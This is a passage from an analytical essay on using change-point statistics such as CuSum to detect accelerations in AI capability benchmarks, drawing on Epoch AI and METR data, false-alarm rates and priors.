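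Epoch found the break using 20 months of later data, but we can estimate when someone monitoring the scores would have noticed it. The scores scatter by about three points around Epoch's two lines, and the gap between the old trend and the new one widened by about seven points a year, so the gap took five months to reach one standard deviation. If an analyst had somehow known both slopes beforehand and applied CuSum to each record-setting model, W would on average have passed both 3.0 and 4.8 in April 2025, a year after the break. Something that doubles every four months would have doubled three times in that year. METR's November 2026 report had a similar lag, since it compared Anthropic's progress before and after October 2025.

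The date of the break is uncertain. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the models, 90% of the dates fell between March 2023 and August 2024. A later Epoch page links the change to September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch estimates progress since then at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability.

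Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) may explain the discrepancy. It finds that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores as well as a faster trend. A fit made of two lines that have to meet can't represent a jump, so the best fit may put the bend a few months early.

In that study, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and judged each curve by how well it predicted later data. Three measures showed acceleration: the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. These concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically. Several curves fitted them about equally well, so Epoch couldn't settle on a growth rate. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which is based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. Epoch notes that it had only about a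 year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

### Breaks that come from chance

Epoch's original comparison of a two-line model with a one-line model gives a Bayes factor of 5.7, a likelihood ratio that accounts for the two-line model's extra flexibility. It would raise the probability that the trend had broken from 10% to 39%.

We calculate from the published fit that if progress had followed one straight line with independent scatter, the best of all those candidate dates would still improve the fit by this much about 3% of the time. That is respectable evidence for a single series chosen in advance. But an analyst who checked ten unrelated series in which nothing had changed would have a 26% chance of finding at least one break this convincing.

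The true figure is probably higher than 3%, because the scatter isn't independent. A record stands until a better model beats it, and neighbouring models often come from the same few companies and share many methods. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, as Epoch points out, although its conclusions held when it interpolated between releases to correct for this.

A bend in the line may also reflect gradual acceleration rather than a sudden break. Epoch's first analysis compared a two-line fit only with a single straight line and left the comparison with smooth exponential growth for later. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its method assumes a single breakpoint, whereas real accelerations might be more continuous.

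### Breaks that come from measuring again

METR's doubling times show how much a trend can move when AI itself has not changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of very long tasks from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The doubling time depends both on the tasks and on where the calculation starts:

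| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(The top row barely changes partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models.)

The revision made growth look faster because it lowered the estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised the estimate for the newer GPT-5 by 55%. Before the revision, METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which included the long-run figure of 196 days. Afterwards it was 107 to 161 days, entirely below that figure. Someone whose alarm depended on that comparison would have raised it only after the revision, with no new model in between. METR considers the new tasks an improvement but thinks they probably track a slightly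 different trend.

A subtler problem is that anyone who tries several start dates and reports the fastest growth will tend to find an acceleration. CuSum also picks the starting month that gives the strongest evidence of a change, but its threshold allows for that search, while a doubling time from the most striking start date does not. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* notes that METR's first suggestion of a speed-up in 2024 rested on only six data points. The post takes the revised figures as confirmation, though it expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. The estimate since 2023 has at least held up so far. Poleg, in *Old/New*, gives METR's later figure, based on 26 models up to April 2026, as about 129 days.

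Revisions to a measure limit how long any rule can go between false alarms. METR published its original tasks in March 2025 and replaced them in January 2026. Suppose a measure is revised once a year and one revision in ten shifts the readings enough to set off the alarm. Revisions alone would then cause a false alarm every ten years on average. An analyst who chose a threshold for one false alarm in a hundred years would get one about every nine, and raising the threshold further would hardly help. It is better to re-measure the old models on the new tasks and restart the rule from there. METR could do this only in part, because some of the old models were no longer available.

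### What the rules still take for granted

All three rules need a stable trend before the change. If the true quiet average is half a standard deviation higher than the analyst thinks, CuSum's score no longer drifts down in quiet times. The threshold meant to give one false alarm in ten years then gives one about every 17 months, and the threshold meant to give one in a hundred years gives one about every 41 months. Errors of this size are easy to make with AI, since Epoch's 90% interval for the earlier slope runs from 6 to 11 points a year. An analyst who assumed 6 when the truth was 11 would be five points too low after a year, which is more than the scatter around the line.

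The trend also has to be stable on the scale the analyst uses, which is similar to Ord's point about chess ratings. The forum post *General capability* compares Epoch's index to IQ. The size of a point depends on modelling assumptions, so a 15-point rise at one level may not be the same improvement as a 15-point rise at another.

The rules also require an assumption about what the readings will look like after the change. If an analyst tunes CuSum for a shift of one standard deviation and the real shift is half that, the delay is again about 17 months at the ten-year threshold and 41 months at the hundred-year one. These delays match those for a wrong baseline because the readings are the same in both cases, so the readings can't show whether the shift is smaller than the analyst assumed or the baseline is wrong. Pollak and Tartakovsky say that the distribution after a change is realistically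 unknown, and they treat the known case as a benchmark for the best possible performance.

Analysts can relax this assumption by using rules, described by Veeravalli and Banerjee, that estimate the size of the shift from the readings or average over many possible sizes. As false alarms become very rare, these rules do as well, to a first approximation, as a rule given the size in advance. But analysts still have to specify the family of possible changes without a past explosion to guide them.

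The last thing to settle is how often a false alarm is tolerable, and this brings back the prior. If the event has a constant hazard and the rule reliably detects it, the odds that the first alarm is real are

average wait for the event ÷ mean time to false alarm, inverted

or, more simply, the mean time to false alarm divided by the average wait for the event. The worried forecaster's 10% by the end of 2028 corresponds to an average wait of about 20 years, and the sceptic's 0.1% to about 2,000 years:

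| Average wait for the event | Alarm is real, if false alarms come every 10 years | Alarm is real, if they come every 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years (worried forecaster) | 33% | 83% |
| 50 years (2% a year) | 17% | 67% |
| 2,000 years (sceptic) | 0.5% | 5% |

The costs of the two errors come back as well. Balancing the cost of false alarms against the cost of delay, with the first-order formula for the delay, gives

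best mean time to false alarm = information per reading × average wait for the event × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a month's delay)

With monthly readings and the information at 0.5, a rate of one false alarm in ten years is right for the worried forecaster if a month's delay is as bad as a false alarm, but right for the sceptic only if a month's delay is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm.
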